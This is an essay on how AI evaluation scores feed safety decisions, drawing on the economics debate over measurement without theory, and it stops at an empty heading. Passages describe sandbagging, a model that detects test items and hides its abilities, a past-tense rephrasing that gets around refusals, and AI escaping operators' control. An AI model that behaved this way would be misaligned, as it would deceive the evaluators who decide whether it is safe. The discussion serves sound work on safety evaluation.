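# Causal models in the interpretation of AI evaluation results for safety decisions

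## How AI test scores enter safety decisions

Companies that develop general-purpose AI systems test each new system before release, and both the companies and governments use the results to judge whether the system is safe enough. An evaluation is any structured test of what an AI system can do or tends to do, and a benchmark is an evaluation with a fixed set of tasks and a score. Evaluation results show what a system did under test conditions, but a safety decision concerns damage that may occur later, often through other people's actions. Anyone who uses the results to judge the risk of that damage has to make assumptions about how it would happen. A causal model is an explicit statement of such assumptions. It specifies which factors produce an outcome and how the outcome would change if one of them changed. Specialists disagree about how much of such a model a safety decision needs.

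In 2025, several developers released new AI models with additional safeguards after their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. General-purpose systems had become able to supply details about pathogens and expert-level laboratory instructions. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review by more than 100 experts with nominees from over 30 countries, lists these releases among the main developments of the year. Inability to rule out such help is not an estimate of how likely an attack is. Someone could have used the same results to defend withholding the models, or releasing them without the extra safeguards, by making different assumptions about who would misuse them and what other obstacles those people would face.

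### Four inferences between score and decision

The path from a score to a decision of this kind runs through four inferences, and each can fail while the others hold.

**From score to capability.** Capability is what a system can do when it tries or when testers make it try, while propensity is what it tends to do unprompted. A biology test of the kind just described concerns capability, and it is only as good as its construct validity, the degree to which it measures what its makers say it measures. Bengio and colleagues find that many benchmarks fall short on construct validity. For example, models can reach the right answer to multiple-choice questions by shortcuts, which inflates the score. Scores can also understate capability. In experiments, models have performed worse under evaluation than in other contexts, which researchers call sandbagging. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*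 (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) points out that testers may also give a model less computing time, fewer attempts or poorer tools than later users will have. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, conclude that evaluations can establish lower bounds on capability but not upper bounds. When a model fails a task, a more skilful tester might still have got it to succeed.

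Predicting how a system will behave in real use from its measured capabilities depends on external validity, the degree to which a result found in one setting holds in another. Bengio and colleagues use the term "evaluation gap" for the finding that results before release do not reliably predict usefulness or risk afterwards. In one experiment they cite, researchers fine-tuned language models to sound warm and empathetic. The altered models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet scored about the same on benchmarks as more reliable models. Testers also cannot foresee every way people will use a system. For example, a model trained to refuse a harmful request may comply when a user rephrases it in the past tense.

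Misuse risk is also difficult to judge from test scores, because a system matters only to the extent that it adds to what people could do anyway. Uplift is the change in what people can achieve, or in risk, when they have the AI system, compared with the tools they would otherwise use. A model that answers every question on a test may give almost no uplift to somebody with a good textbook and a trained colleague.

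A hazard is a possible source of damage, such as a dangerous capability, and harm is the damage that occurs. Question-and-answer tests don't measure the obstacles between the two. A would-be attacker with correct instructions still needs materials, equipment, practical skill and luck, and may face defences. Bengio and colleagues note that in biology and chemistry it remains difficult to assess how far material barriers still hold such people back.

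**From harm to an acceptable level of risk.** Even with a perfect forecast of harm, someone must still decide how much risk to tolerate in a release, and for what benefit. In civil aviation, for example, the US Federal Aviation Administration requires that failures which would prevent continued safe flight and landing occur less than once in a billion flight hours. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) converts this limit to one such event in about 114,000 aircraft years. For general-purpose AI, Bengio and colleagues find no established mechanism for validating, before release, a developer's decision to accept a risk. Leading developers mostly use capability thresholds instead, which are levels of capability at which a developer or a law requires a stated response, such as stronger safeguards. Because these thresholds don't measure use or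 harm, whoever sets them needs some view of both, whether or not it is written down.

### What a capability test contributes to an estimate of harm

Safety engineers treat risk as a combination of how likely a harm is and how severe it would be. A risk model is a causal model of a path from hazard to harm, with a probability for each step and a size for the harm. For deliberate misuse, Murray and colleagues, who work at the organisation SaferAI, build their models from four factors. In simplified form:

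expected harm per year = number of actors × attempts per actor per year × probability that an attempt succeeds × harm per success

An AI system could change any of the four, but a capability test does not bear equally on all of them.

| Factor | How an AI system could raise it | What a capability test contributes |
|---|---|---|
| Number of actors | Brings the attack within reach of less skilled people | Little directly; motives, cost and ease of use also matter |
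| Attempts per actor | Speeds up or automates the work | Something, if the test records speed, cost or autonomy |
| Probability of success | Helps with steps at which the actor would otherwise fail | Most, for the steps that the test tasks resemble |
| Harm per success | Allows, for instance, larger ransom demands | Little; targets and defences matter more |

Suppose 50 criminal groups each attempt 10 ransomware attacks a year, 2% of attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim $100,000. That makes 500 attempts, 10 successes and $1 million of expected harm a year. If an AI system doubles the probability of success and nothing else changes, expected harm doubles to $2 million. If the system also lets each group make five times as many attempts, expected harm rises to $10 million. The system could get the same score on a test of writing attack code in both cases.

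In the example, estimating the absolute level of harm requires all four factors, but estimating the ratio of harm with the system to harm without it requires only the factors that the system changes, because the others cancel. If only the probability of success changes, the ratio of the two probabilities is the ratio of the two risks. Some developers state their risk tolerance in these relative terms, as "marginal risk", meaning the risk that a new model adds to what existing models and other technologies already pose. Leaving out the other factors depends on the causal claim that the system doesn't change them.

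Suppose the 2% probability of success comes from three steps that must all succeed, with probabilities of 80%, 25% and 10%. An AI system that makes the first step certain raises the total only to 2.5%, while one that raises the last step from 10% to 20% doubles the total to 4%. An AI system could therefore score much higher on a benchmark for the first step while adding little to the risk of harm.

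Phishing may be a real case of an AI capability that did not lead to much more harm. *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (Lukošiūtė and Swanda, 2025) observes that language models write effective phishing emails, and that one would naively expect many more attacks after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The FBI's complaint centre recorded no notable increase in reported phishing from 2022 to 2023. The Anti-Phishing Working Group, an industry body, saw attacks rise gradually until March 2023 and then fall sharply, which it attributed to the closure of a free domain name service. Lukošiūtė and Swanda infer that writing the email was probably not what limited attackers. They also mention Cormac Herley's older argument that scammers write implausible emails on purpose, so that only the most gullible reply. If so, studies of fluent emails measured the wrong skill.

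This evidence is only suggestive. Reported attacks are an imperfect measure of actual attacks, and Lukošiūtė and Swanda acknowledge that criminals may have been slow to adopt the tools. The figures are also old for this field. By early 2026, Bengio and colleagues had reported that criminal groups and state-associated attackers were actively using general-purpose AI in their operations. The phishing case supports the claim that a capability can advance for a year or so without a matching rise in harm, but it gives no reason to expect the same of other capabilities, or of phishing later on.

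Multiplying the four averages understates expected harm if the most skilled groups also make the most attempts and choose the richest victims. For some risks, such as an AI system escaping its operators' control, there are no human attackers to count and no past frequency to start from, so a model of these risks needs other factors.

### How much of the chain a decision needs

Lukošiūtė and Swanda, both at Cisco Systems, take the most demanding view. They argue that risk assessment means identifying a hazard, analysing how often it will lead to an event, and analysing the consequences. A capability benchmark identifies the hazard and provides part of the frequency analysis. It leaves out whether attackers will adopt the tool, which they say depends on whether it cuts costs, lets operations grow, requires little expertise and helps evade defences. On this view, measuring capability alone gives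 no information about the size of the risk. Murray and colleagues similarly argue that developers' frameworks set thresholds for capabilities, which are only the source of risk, rather than for the risks themselves.

Two reviews from 2026 describe AI test results as a common input to release decisions, but neither considers them sufficient for judging risk. Ziosi and colleagues write that capability assessments "alone cannot express risk" and that developers have little guidance on how to use the results in risk models. Bengio and colleagues hold that benchmark results alone cannot reliably predict real-world risk. In cybersecurity, measuring capability is itself difficult. The National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026) finds no widely accepted framework for evaluating how well AI systems perform offensive or defensive tasks, and concludes that the resulting uncertainty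 limits how well policy makers can calibrate their responses.

Benchmark scores can be evidence about risk even if they are not enough on their own. Murray and colleagues use benchmarks as "key risk indicators", measurable quantities that serve as indirect evidence for the factors in a risk model. In effect, they ask experts how likely a given attack step would be to succeed if a certain task were the hardest that the AI system could solve. The indicator carries information about risk only through a stated link, which in this method is expert judgement. *The limits of black box evaluations*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, sets a weaker requirement. It argues that tests which look only at an AI model's inputs and outputs are not sufficient without further assumptions, and these assumptions need not be a quantified model.

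Developers' practice comes closest to the view that a simple rule or expert judgement is enough, without a causal model. Ziosi and colleagues distinguish two kinds of threshold. If a model crosses a "tripwire", the developer does not release it or stops developing it. On a "ladder", each level requires a specified set of safety and security measures. One developer's framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), defines "critical capability levels" at which models may pose a heightened risk of severe harm unless the developer takes countermeasures, and adds an "alert threshold" for early warning. The assessors gave the company half marks for monitoring risk and advised it to track indicators other than capabilities.

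Deciding by a rule fixed in advance has advantages. The rule is quick to apply, and outsiders can check whether the developer kept to it. A full risk model needs figures on how many attackers there are and how they behave. Nobody may have those figures, and a precise-looking total can hide how uncertain they are. Ziosi and colleagues report the same worry from the general literature on risk, where numerical scores can compress uncertainty and give a false sense of precision. Murray and colleagues favour explicit models but accept that they have some limits. Specialists can often judge an overall outcome, such as whether a state-backed group would get into a network, from knowledge they could not spell out. Breaking the judgement into small steps forces them to name particular routes and miss others. Different specialists may also imagine different routes, so that the combined estimate describes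 no coherent attack. Murray and colleagues therefore stop splitting a step when the choice of sub-steps would add more error than it removes.

Thresholds are still compatible with causal thinking, and a threshold may summarise a causal model that somebody worked out earlier. Meta and Anthropic both describe threat modelling, a structured attempt to map how misuse could happen, as part of their procedures. The objection is that outsiders cannot see the causal model from a threshold alone, or tell when it is out of date. If attackers find an easier substitute for the step that used to stop them, the risk changes but the threshold does not. An explicit model can at least be corrected. If it predicts a tenfold rise in damage and no rise appears, its makers know that it needs revising.

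A middle position holds that a decision needs only part of a causal model. Murray and colleagues describe Rodriguez and colleagues' (2025) analysis of AI-assisted cyberattacks. Rodriguez's team asked experts to identify the bottlenecks in representative attacks, meaning steps that take at least 10% of an attack's total resources, and then measured how much AI reduces the resources those steps need. Testers and defenders can use such an analysis to decide which steps to focus on without estimating total damage.

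*Declare and Justify* (2024) describes the usual procedure for testing whether a model is dangerous. Evaluators list the ways a system could cause harm, design proxy tasks for them, and try to get the model to do the tasks. If it can, that triggers an action such as withholding release. Evaluators who treat failure on the proxy tasks as reassuring have to assume that it carries over to the real threat. This assumption is sound if nobody could carry out the real threat without the ability that the proxy measures, and if the list of threats is complete. The paper asks developers to state and justify such assumptions, but not to give a probability for every step.

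A partial model is appealing because if one necessary factor in the multiplication above is close to zero, so is the product, and nobody has to estimate the other factors. But to argue for safety this way, a developer must show that the factor is close to zero. When the factor is a capability, this requires an upper bound, which Barnett and Thiergart say evaluations cannot supply. In the biology decisions of 2025, the developers could not rule out the capability, and the material barriers that might have served as the near-zero factor were also hard to assess.

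## The argument over measurement without theory in economics

Economists have argued since the 1940s about how much causal theory a measurement needs before anyone can use it to choose a policy. The dispute began over business cycles, the recurrent expansions and recessions of whole economies. In 1946 Arthur Burns and Wesley Mitchell published *Measuring Business Cycles*, a statistical study from the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER). The Cowles Commission, a research group at the University of Chicago, was trying to describe the same cycles with systems of equations for the behaviour of consumers, workers and firms. Koopmans (1947), a member of the Commission, reviewed the book in *Measurement Without Theory* and objected that Burns and Mitchell had chosen and summarised their facts with almost no help from theory.

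### What Burns and Mitchell measured

Burns and Mitchell started by defining a business cycle as expansions that occur at about the same time in many economic activities, followed by equally general recessions, contractions and revivals. Under this definition, the sequence recurs but is not periodic, and a cycle lasts from just over one year to ten or twelve years.

They then treated every series of figures in the same way. They removed seasonal variation, marked the low and high points, and divided each cycle, from one trough to the next, into nine stages. They expressed the value at each stage as a percentage of the series' average over that cycle. For example, if iron output averages 200 tonnes over a cycle and is 150 in the first trough, 260 at the peak and 170 in the last trough, these values become 75%, 130% and 85%, a rise of 55 percentage points and a fall of 45. They averaged such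 figures over many cycles to find a typical pattern for each series. Burns and Mitchell also defined a "reference cycle" by the dates around which the turning points of many series clustered, and recorded whether each series usually turned before or after those dates.

To test whether cycles had changed over the decades, they examined seven American series, including pig iron production, orders for railway freight cars, bond yields and share prices. They found only mild signs of change, small compared with the variation from one cycle to the next.

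Mitchell held theory back because he rejected the standard assumption that people calculate their own advantage, and because he wanted conclusions that others could check against records. In *Another look at Wesley C. Mitchell's Economic Methodology*, Fucidji and Neris defend him against the charge of naive fact-gathering by pointing out that he and Burns chose their variables after studying nine existing theories of the business cycle, even though they did not build those theories into the measurements.

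### Koopmans's case for theory

Koopmans opened with a precedent that favoured his opponents. Johannes Kepler found simple laws in Tycho Brahe's measurements of the planets' positions without a correct theory of why planets move, and Isaac Newton later derived those laws from a general law of gravitation. Koopmans called *Measuring Business Cycles* an important contribution to the "Kepler stage" of economics. But he did not think economists should wait for a Newton of their own, for two reasons. Newton had also used Galileo's experiments, and nobody can experiment on a whole economy to separate one cause from another. Economists also already knew something about the motives and habits of the people whose actions produce the data, while Kepler had no comparable knowledge of material bodies.

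Koopmans held that even large-scale observation needs theory, because someone must decide which variables are relevant. For example, wide swings in short-term interest rates may be unimportant if employment is steady, and a fall in machinery output matters less if consumer goods output rises to offset it. Burns and Mitchell had justified their seven series in a few lines, on the grounds that theoretical studies stressed them and the records were long.

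The reference cycle also contained a hypothesis, because it arranged all the series around one common movement. Koopmans likened this to the psychologist Charles Spearman's hypothesis that a single mental factor is common to all abilities. He allowed that a one-dimensional description might be a good first approximation, as circular orbits had been for the planets. But researchers can calculate an average date for the turning points of many series, or an average score on many mental tests, even if they have no single cause.

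His argument about policy starts from the fact that several relations hold at once. In the invented market below, *p* is the price, and demand and supply both grow from year to year.

| Year | Demand | Supply | Price | Quantity sold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 − *p* | *p* | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 12 − *p* | *p* + 1 | 5.5 | 6.5 |
| 3 | 14 − *p* | *p* + 2 | 6 | 8 |

Official records would contain only the prices and quantities, and in them quantity rises by exactly 3 units for each extra unit of price. Neither buyers nor sellers behave that way. A forecaster who extends the pattern to year 4 will be right if growth continues as before. But if the government caps the price at 5 in year 3, the pattern implies that 5 units will come to market, while sellers will actually offer 7.

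Structural work estimates the mechanism that produces the data, which here means the demand and supply equations. Reduced-form work estimates a relation or an effect without modelling the whole mechanism. A quantity is identified if the data and the stated assumptions together allow only one value for it. *Identification Problems in Economic Model Construction* (Koopmans, 1949) separates the step of inferring a joint probability distribution from the observations from the later step of inferring the parameters of economic behaviour from that distribution. In the market above, more years of the same growth would help with the first step but not the second.

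Koopmans argued that an economic regularity usually depends on many patterns of behaviour together, and that habits, technology and government policies all change. He was answering an objection he anticipated, that a regularity will last as long as the behaviour beneath it, and he granted that a single pattern may be fairly stable for a time. He therefore called a regularity that nobody has traced to behaviour "an instrument of unknown reliability". Such a regularity does not help judge what a new policy would do. He complained that Burns and Mitchell studied economic movements as if they were the eruptions of a volcano whose interior nobody could ever enter.

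Koopmans also argued that statistical inference needs a stated probability model of how chance enters the data. The length and height of a cycle result from many small shocks that accumulate. Burns and Mitchell reduced long monthly series to a handful of cycles and so discarded information about the separate relations, which may be one reason they found so little change.

Their measures could also mislead. Average cycles in the book tend to look triangular, with sharp peaks and troughs. But a researcher who places the peak at the highest point of a series will tend to pick months in which chance pushed the figure up. Averaging over many cycles does not remove this error, because it has the same sign each time. Koopmans still accepted other evidence in the book that many turning points are sharp. He also accepted that researchers often cannot test the assumptions behind stronger methods on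 the same data, so the results are only as good as those assumptions.

### Vining's defence of discovery

Rutledge Vining, a junior member of the NBER's research staff, replied to Koopmans in 1949. In the passages that Fucidji and Neris quote, he assumes that a discerning observer has some hypothesis in mind. He complained that Koopmans had judged a work of discovery by rules for estimating and testing existing hypotheses. In his view, economists had hardly begun to classify and describe the variation they wanted to explain. Vining also doubted that the individual was the right unit to start from, because an economy might behave in ways that nobody could deduce from the behaviour of the people in it.

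Vining also thought that Koopmans had specified the mathematical form of the Cowles theory but very little economic content, and that nobody had shown that equations for preferences and technology were stable. Pinzón Fuchs (2016), in *Macroeconometric modeling as a "photographic description of reality"*, quotes Vining's warning that insisting on these untested methods alone would put "a strait jacket on economic research".

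Koopmans answered that economists have an advantage over physicists because they are among the "molecules" of economic life and can question the others. He added that nobody can tell whether one hypothesis is better than another unless investigators state them formally.

Vining's reply fairly described the state of economics in 1949. According to Fucidji and Neris, Edmond Malinvaud, himself an econometrician, looking back on the exchange in 1972, judged the NBER's search for regularities well founded because the probabilistic approach had not yet produced tangible results. But Vining did not answer the argument about policy. He doubted that usefulness to policy makers was a good test of research, whereas Koopmans had asked for something more specific, the ability to predict what happens when a policy changes. Someone may well discover the regularity in the market above without any theory,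 but it will still fail when the government caps the price.

### Friedman's challenge and Christ's test

Milton Friedman, who had studied under Burns and Mitchell, joined the University of Chicago in 1946 and became a persistent critic of the Cowles Commission. *The Cowles Commission and the Emerging Chicago School* (Dimand and Rivot, 2020) reports that he repeatedly asked in the Commission's seminars how anyone could choose a model when many were possible for the same period. Jacob Marschak, the Commission's research director, once replied that more data would eventually reveal the true one. Good fit alone could not settle the choice because, as Koopmans himself had observed in 1941, economic series are so closely interrelated that a researcher can often get a good fit by picking out a few of them. In a memorandum to the Rockefeller Foundation, which was considering whether to fund the Commission,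 Friedman proposed that the Commission's members specify in advance what they would regard as failure.

Carl Christ, a researcher at the Commission, carried out a test of the kind that Friedman wanted. Christ (1951), in *A Test of an Econometric Model for the United States, 1921-1947*, revised a sixteen-equation model of the American economy by his former colleague Lawrence Klein. He then compared its forecasts for 1948, a year outside the data used to fit it, with those of two naive rules:

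next year's value = this year's value

next year's value = this year's value + the change since last year

If output was 100 last year and is 104 this year, the rules forecast 104 and 108. Neither contains any economics.

The model did no better than the naive forecasts. Its errors were larger for about half the variables, and its average error was, if anything, larger. Friedman congratulated Christ on an objective test and concluded that it was "an act of pure faith" to claim that the model could predict the effects of policy changes. Pinzón Fuchs recounts that Klein rejected the test, argued that Christ had used faulty data for 1946 and 1947, when the government was revising the national accounts, and pointed to his own earlier forecasts. Klein's forecast of net national product for 1946 was $121.6 billion, about 6% above Christ's figure of $115.2 billion for the outcome.

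One year is a very small test, and Klein's complaint about the data was reasonable. In a 1949 draft, Christ replied more generally that even if a naive rule forecasts as well as a structural model, the rule cannot be used to predict what would happen under a different policy. That is correct, as the price cap shows, but it gives no reason to believe that Klein's particular equations would predict the policy effect correctly. That required separate evidence, and a poor forecast was some evidence against the equations.

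Decades later, Cooper (1972), in *The Predictive Performance of Quarterly Econometric Models of the United States*, was still asking whether any available model forecast better than a purely mechanical scheme. That same year, Charles Nelson reported that simple equations, each using only the past values of one series, often forecast better than a large model of the American economy.

### Policies that change the relation they rely on

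By the 1970s economists were using large models in the Cowles tradition to advise governments. Robert Lucas argued in *Econometric Policy Evaluation: A Critique* (1976) that the equations in these models were not structural enough for this purpose. People act on their expectations about policy. When a government adopts a new policy rule, those expectations and people's behaviour change, and so do the coefficients that economists estimated under the old rule.

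Suppose that unemployment, in per cent, depends on how far inflation differs from what people expected:

unemployment = 5 − 0.5 × (inflation − expected inflation)

The central bank aims at 2% inflation. By chance, inflation comes out at 1%, 2% or 3% in different years, but everyone expects 2%, so unemployment is 5.5%, 5% or 4.5%. A researcher who has no data on expectations will find that another equation fits perfectly:

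unemployment = 6 − 0.5 × inflation

According to this equation, raising inflation to 6% would cut unemployment to 3%. If the bank tries this, unemployment falls to 3% while people still expect 2% inflation, but returns to 5% once they expect 6%. The data from the new period fit the equation unemployment = 8 − 0.5 × inflation. The researcher could not have predicted this change from the old data, and another fifty years of data under the old policy would only have made the wrong prediction look more certain.

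American experience seemed to bear Lucas out. Between 1969 and 1975, inflation rose from about 5.5% to about 9%, and unemployment rose from about 3.5% to about 8.5%. This was not a clean test, because the price of oil had also risen steeply. The critique also does not show how much behaviour will change in any given case. If a policy adjustment is small and people already regard it as normal, their behaviour may hardly change, in which case the old equation will still work.

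The critique also raised the standard for what counts as structural, which made such models harder to defend. In *Macroeconomics and Reality* (1980), Christopher Sims called the restrictions that modellers used to identify their equations "incredible". Modellers often left a variable out of an equation because identification required it, not because they had reason to think it had no effect. Sims proposed vector autoregressions, in which each variable depends on the recent past of all the variables, with few restrictions from theory. Dimand and Rivot regard this as a revival of the Burns and Mitchell approach with more advanced statistics. Vector autoregressions still require causal assumptions, however. To estimate how a rise in interest rates affects output, economists must make assumptions about which movements in interest rates were independent of the rest of the economy.

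### How much structure a particular decision needs

Marschak had already limited the claim for structural models in *Economic Measurements for Policy and Prediction* (1953). He held that knowledge is useful if it helps someone make the best decision, and he asked what knowledge each decision requires. His example was a tax on a monopolist's product. The two invented markets below are competitive instead, to keep the arithmetic simpler. In both, sellers receive the price *p* less a tax of *t* on each unit.

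| | Market A | Market B |
|---|---|---|
| Demand | 100 − 2*p* | 75 − 1.5*p* |
| Supply | 2(*p* − *t*) | 3(*p* − *t*) |
| Quantity sold | 50 − *t* | 50 − *t* |
| Tax that raises the most revenue | 25 | 25 |
| Units offered if the price is capped at 12 with no tax | 24 | 36 |

Suppose the government has changed the tax several times while demand and supply stayed the same. It can then estimate the line 50 − *t* directly from past taxes and sales. Revenue is *t* × (50 − *t*), which is greatest at a tax of 25, so the government needs only the line for this decision and does not have to know whether it is dealing with market A or market B. The line's intercept and slope are combinations of the demand and supply parameters, and many different sets of parameters would give the same line.

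If the tax has never changed, however, the government cannot estimate the line and has to work out the effect of a tax from demand and supply. If it plans a price cap, it needs to know the supply curve. For many policy questions, researchers need only certain combinations of structural parameters, which are often easier to identify than the parameters themselves. James Heckman later named this principle "Marschak's maxim".

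Marschak's point explains when the failure Lucas described is likely. A reduced-form relation can guide a choice among the kinds of policies people have already lived under, but it becomes unreliable when the new policy lies outside that experience. Even so, using the line requires some theory, because it depends on the causal claim that past changes in the tax were unrelated to other influences on sales. If the government had usually raised the tax when demand was strong, past data would make the tax look less damaging to sales than it is.

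### Fragile regressions and the turn to research design

Economists often study policies that governments chose for reasons related to the outcome, and they try to correct for this by adding control variables to a regression. In *Let's Take the Con out of Econometrics* (1983), Edward Leamer showed how much the estimated effect can depend on which controls they add. He used data on murder and punishment in 44 American states around 1950. An ordinary regression with all the available variables implied that each additional execution prevented about 13 murders, with a standard error of about 7.

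Leamer then imagined five readers with different beliefs about the causes of murder. For each reader, he sorted the variables into those that certainly belonged in the equation and those that were doubtful. He calculated the lowest and highest estimates the reader could get by including, dropping or combining the doubtful variables.

| Leamer's name for the reader | What the reader believes | Lowest estimate | Highest estimate |
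|---|---|---|---|
| Right winger | Punishment matters most | −22.6 | −0.9 |
| Rational maximizer | The economic return to crime matters | −15.9 | −10.2 |
| Eye-for-an-eye | Only the risk of execution certainly matters | −28.7 | 1.9 |
| Bleeding heart | Poverty causes murder | −25.6 | 12.4 |
| Crime of passion | Punishment is a doubtful influence | −17.3 | 4.1 |

Each estimate is the change in the number of murders per additional execution. Three of the five readers could conclude either that executions prevent murders or that they cause them. Leamer judged any inference about deterrence from these data too fragile to believe.

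Edward Leamer's bounds probably overstate the problem. Michael McAleer and colleagues objected in 1985 that the extremes may come from specifications that no economist would defend, and the bounds don't show how plausible each estimate is. But researchers rarely reported in published papers which other specifications they had tried. Later experiments have studied the effect of such choices directly by having many teams analyse the same data.

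In 1986 Robert LaLonde checked standard methods in another way, against a randomised trial of an American programme that gave work experience to people with poor job prospects. He replaced the trial's control group with people from national surveys, as economists without a trial would have had to do, and applied the usual statistical corrections. Many of the resulting estimates were far from the trial's result, and some had the wrong sign. The standard tests of a model's fit did not reliably show which estimates to trust.

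Joshua Angrist and Jörn-Steffen Pischke named the response to these problems in *The Credibility Revolution in Empirical Economics* (2010). They argued that empirical work had improved mainly through better research design, not through the sensitivity analysis that Leamer recommended. A researcher looks for a situation in which chance, or something close to it, decided who received the treatment, instead of trying to list every other influence on the outcome. The situation may be a randomised trial, a lottery, an eligibility cut-off, or a law that changed in one place but not in a similar place nearby.

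The death penalty again served as an example. John Donohue and Justin Wolfers had compared murder rates in the United States with those in Canada, which carried out no executions after 1962, and rates in American states that lost the death penalty through a 1972 Supreme Court decision with those in states that already had none. The murder rates moved in similar ways, which gave little support to claims of strong deterrence. Readers can assess such a comparison without a full theory of murder, but to accept it they must assume that the two groups would otherwise have followed similar paths.

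### What the new designs leave out

Critics replied that researchers were choosing their questions to suit the available experiments. Angus Deaton, in *Instruments, Randomization, and Learning about Development* (2010), stressed that a study of this kind often measures the effect on an unrepresentative group. Suppose a town allocates places on a training course by lottery. Of its residents, 20% attend only if they win, and the course raises their yearly earnings by $1,000. Another 30% attend whether or not they win, and gain $200. The remaining 50% never attend and would gain nothing. A comparison of winners and losers, adjusted for attendance rates, measures the $1,000 effect, because only the first group's attendance depends on the lottery. A town that wants to make the course compulsory needs the average effect over all residents, which is $260.

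Deaton also argued that even a perfect trial shows only whether a project worked, on average, where researchers tried it. Without knowing why it worked, nobody can say whether it will work elsewhere. There are now formal rules for applying results from one setting to another, but they require a causal model of how the settings differ.

In *Structural vs. Atheoretic Approaches to Econometrics* (2010), Michael Keane argued that all econometric work, including the newer methods, depends heavily on prior assumptions, and that structural researchers differ mainly in stating theirs. For example, Angrist used the US draft lottery during the Vietnam War to estimate that military service lowered the later earnings of white veterans by about 15%. The lottery numbers were random, but the estimate also assumes that they affected earnings only through military service. Heckman pointed out in 1997 that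 this assumption would fail if employers gave less training to men who were likely to be drafted. Randomisation does not rule that out, so the researcher needs a view of how employers behave.

Guido Imbens defended the new designs in *Better LATE Than Nothing* (2010). LATE stands for local average treatment effect, which is the $1,000 in the training example. Imbens agreed that researchers would often have chosen to estimate a different quantity. He still thought a credible answer to a narrower question was better than a full answer that rests on assumptions few people believe. Researchers can report the effect for the group they observed and then extrapolate to other people as a separate step, so that readers can see which conclusions depend on the data and which on assumptions.

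This defence works when somebody takes the second step and labels it as extrapolation. The town in the example would be wrong to read $1,000 as the gain from compulsory attendance. Heckman's *Building Bridges* (2010) proposed starting from the decision instead. Following Marschak, researchers would first state the policy question, then work out which effects it depends on, and make only the assumptions needed to estimate those effects.

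### Which arguments held up

Koopmans was right that measurement requires some theory, and his opponents were closer to this view than the title of his review implies. Vining accepted that observers have hypotheses, and Burns and Mitchell had consulted existing theories before choosing their series. Finn Kydland and Prescott, who built influential theoretical models of the business cycle, later wrote that they agreed "completely" with Koopmans on this point. But choosing relevant variables takes much less theory than estimating a full system of equations, and the history does not support the idea that the full system must come first.

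The claim that probability models must come from economic theory has held up less well. In a randomised trial, the researcher sets the probabilities with which treatment is assigned, and knowing them is enough for a valid test of whether the treatment had any effect, without a theory of the behaviour involved. Koopmans had ruled out experiments only on whole economies, and his 1949 reply mentioned small-scale experiments as a way to learn about individual behaviour. Economists still cannot run a trial on a whole economy, but they have run many on policies such as training courses and school grants.

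His argument about policy has held up best, in the narrower form that Marschak gave it. A well-measured effect may be enough when a decision resembles past ones, but a decision that introduces something new also requires some model of behaviour. A few such models have passed the kind of test that Friedman demanded. Before the BART rail system opened in the San Francisco area in 1972, Daniel McFadden and colleagues studied how commuters traded time against money when choosing between cars and buses. They forecast that 6.3% of commuters would use the new trains. The official forecast was 15%, and the actual share was 6.2%. Correlations in past rail use could not have produced McFadden's forecast, because the service did not yet exist.

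Petra Todd and Kenneth Wolpin provided a stronger test in 2006 by comparing their model with a randomised trial. Mexico had begun to pay poor families to keep their children in school, and had assigned villages to the programme at random. Todd and Wolpin fitted a model of parents' decisions without using data on how families responded to the grants. One cost of sending a child to school is the wage the child could have earned, so differences in children's wages showed how parents respond to such costs, and a grant works like a cut in that wage. The model predicted the trial's effects reasonably well. Todd and Wolpin then used it to compare untried grant schemes, and found one that would increase schooling more at a similar cost.

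These are favourable cases. McFadden and his colleagues were forecasting a choice that commuters already made every day, with one option added, and Todd and Wolpin could check their model against a trial. Klein's model had to represent an entire economy, and there were only a few years of new data to check its forecasts against. Sims's objection to unsupported restrictions is most serious when a policy has no close precedent and nobody can run a trial. Those are also the cases where a model is most needed and its assumptions are hardest to check.

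## What a score can imply without further assumptions

AI testers can give a system any input as often as they like, but they see only a tiny part of what it could do. Most of their tests are black-box tests, which examine a system's inputs and outputs but not the computation in between. A score from such a test summarises the outputs observed for the inputs tested, and any conclusion about other inputs needs a further assumption.

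### Two systems that defeat any black-box test

The Effective Altruism Forum post mentioned earlier relies on two imaginary systems. Suppose a test measures whether a system could help someone make a biological weapon. One system is a look-up table that holds only the correct answers to the test items, so it gets full marks but cannot answer any other question. The other system checks whether each input belongs to the test. If it does, the system passes it to a component that gives ignorant answers. Otherwise, the system uses its full abilities. It shows no dangerous capability on the test but could have any capability outside it.

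A score, high or low, therefore does not prove whether a system has a capability beyond the test items. Designing better items would not solve this, because someone could have built the table or the component to produce whatever answers the testers observe. The same argument applies to tests of propensity. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) presents a formal result that if a system can recognise tests, its behaviour alone cannot establish whether it is aligned, meaning that its aims match what its developers intended.

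The post argues that people who dismiss the two examples are relying on knowledge from outside the test, such as how developers train these systems, and that they often leave this knowledge unstated. It does not claim that any real system works like the examples.

Testers can choose designs that make the necessary assumptions easier to defend. If they write new items after the developer has finished training a system, a look-up table cannot contain the answers. The textbook *AI Measurement Science* (Truong and Koyejo, 2025) suggests comparing scores on items from before and after the end of a system's training data, since a large gap may mean that the system memorised the older items. If testers draw items at random from real users' requests and submit them in the same form, the second imaginary system cannot recognise them, and ordinary sampling theory applies. For example, if a system fails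 on none of 300 randomly drawn requests, testers can be 95% confident that its failure rate on such requests is below about 1%. To show that the rate is below one in a million, they would need about 3 million requests without a failure. However, there may be no real requests to draw from before release, and the requests may change afterwards.

A test result can change how likely a conclusion is without proving it. In an invented case, an assessor thinks there is a 50% chance that a system has a dangerous capability. A system without the capability never shows it on the test. A system with the capability shows it 90% of the time, or never if it is hiding the capability. If the test shows no sign of the capability, and the assessor believes that one in ten capable systems would hide it, the probability falls from 50% to about 16%. If half of them would hide it, the probability falls only to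 about 35%. More tests of the same kind could lower these figures to about 9% and 33%, but no lower, because a system that hides the capability does so on every test.

Positive results need fewer assumptions than negative ones. A system that has written working attack code during a test can write that code, whatever its other abilities. Even the look-up table would be dangerous if its stored answers were instructions for a weapon. This difference is one reason Barnett and Thiergart distinguish between lower and upper bounds on capability.

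### Bounds on what the test leaves out

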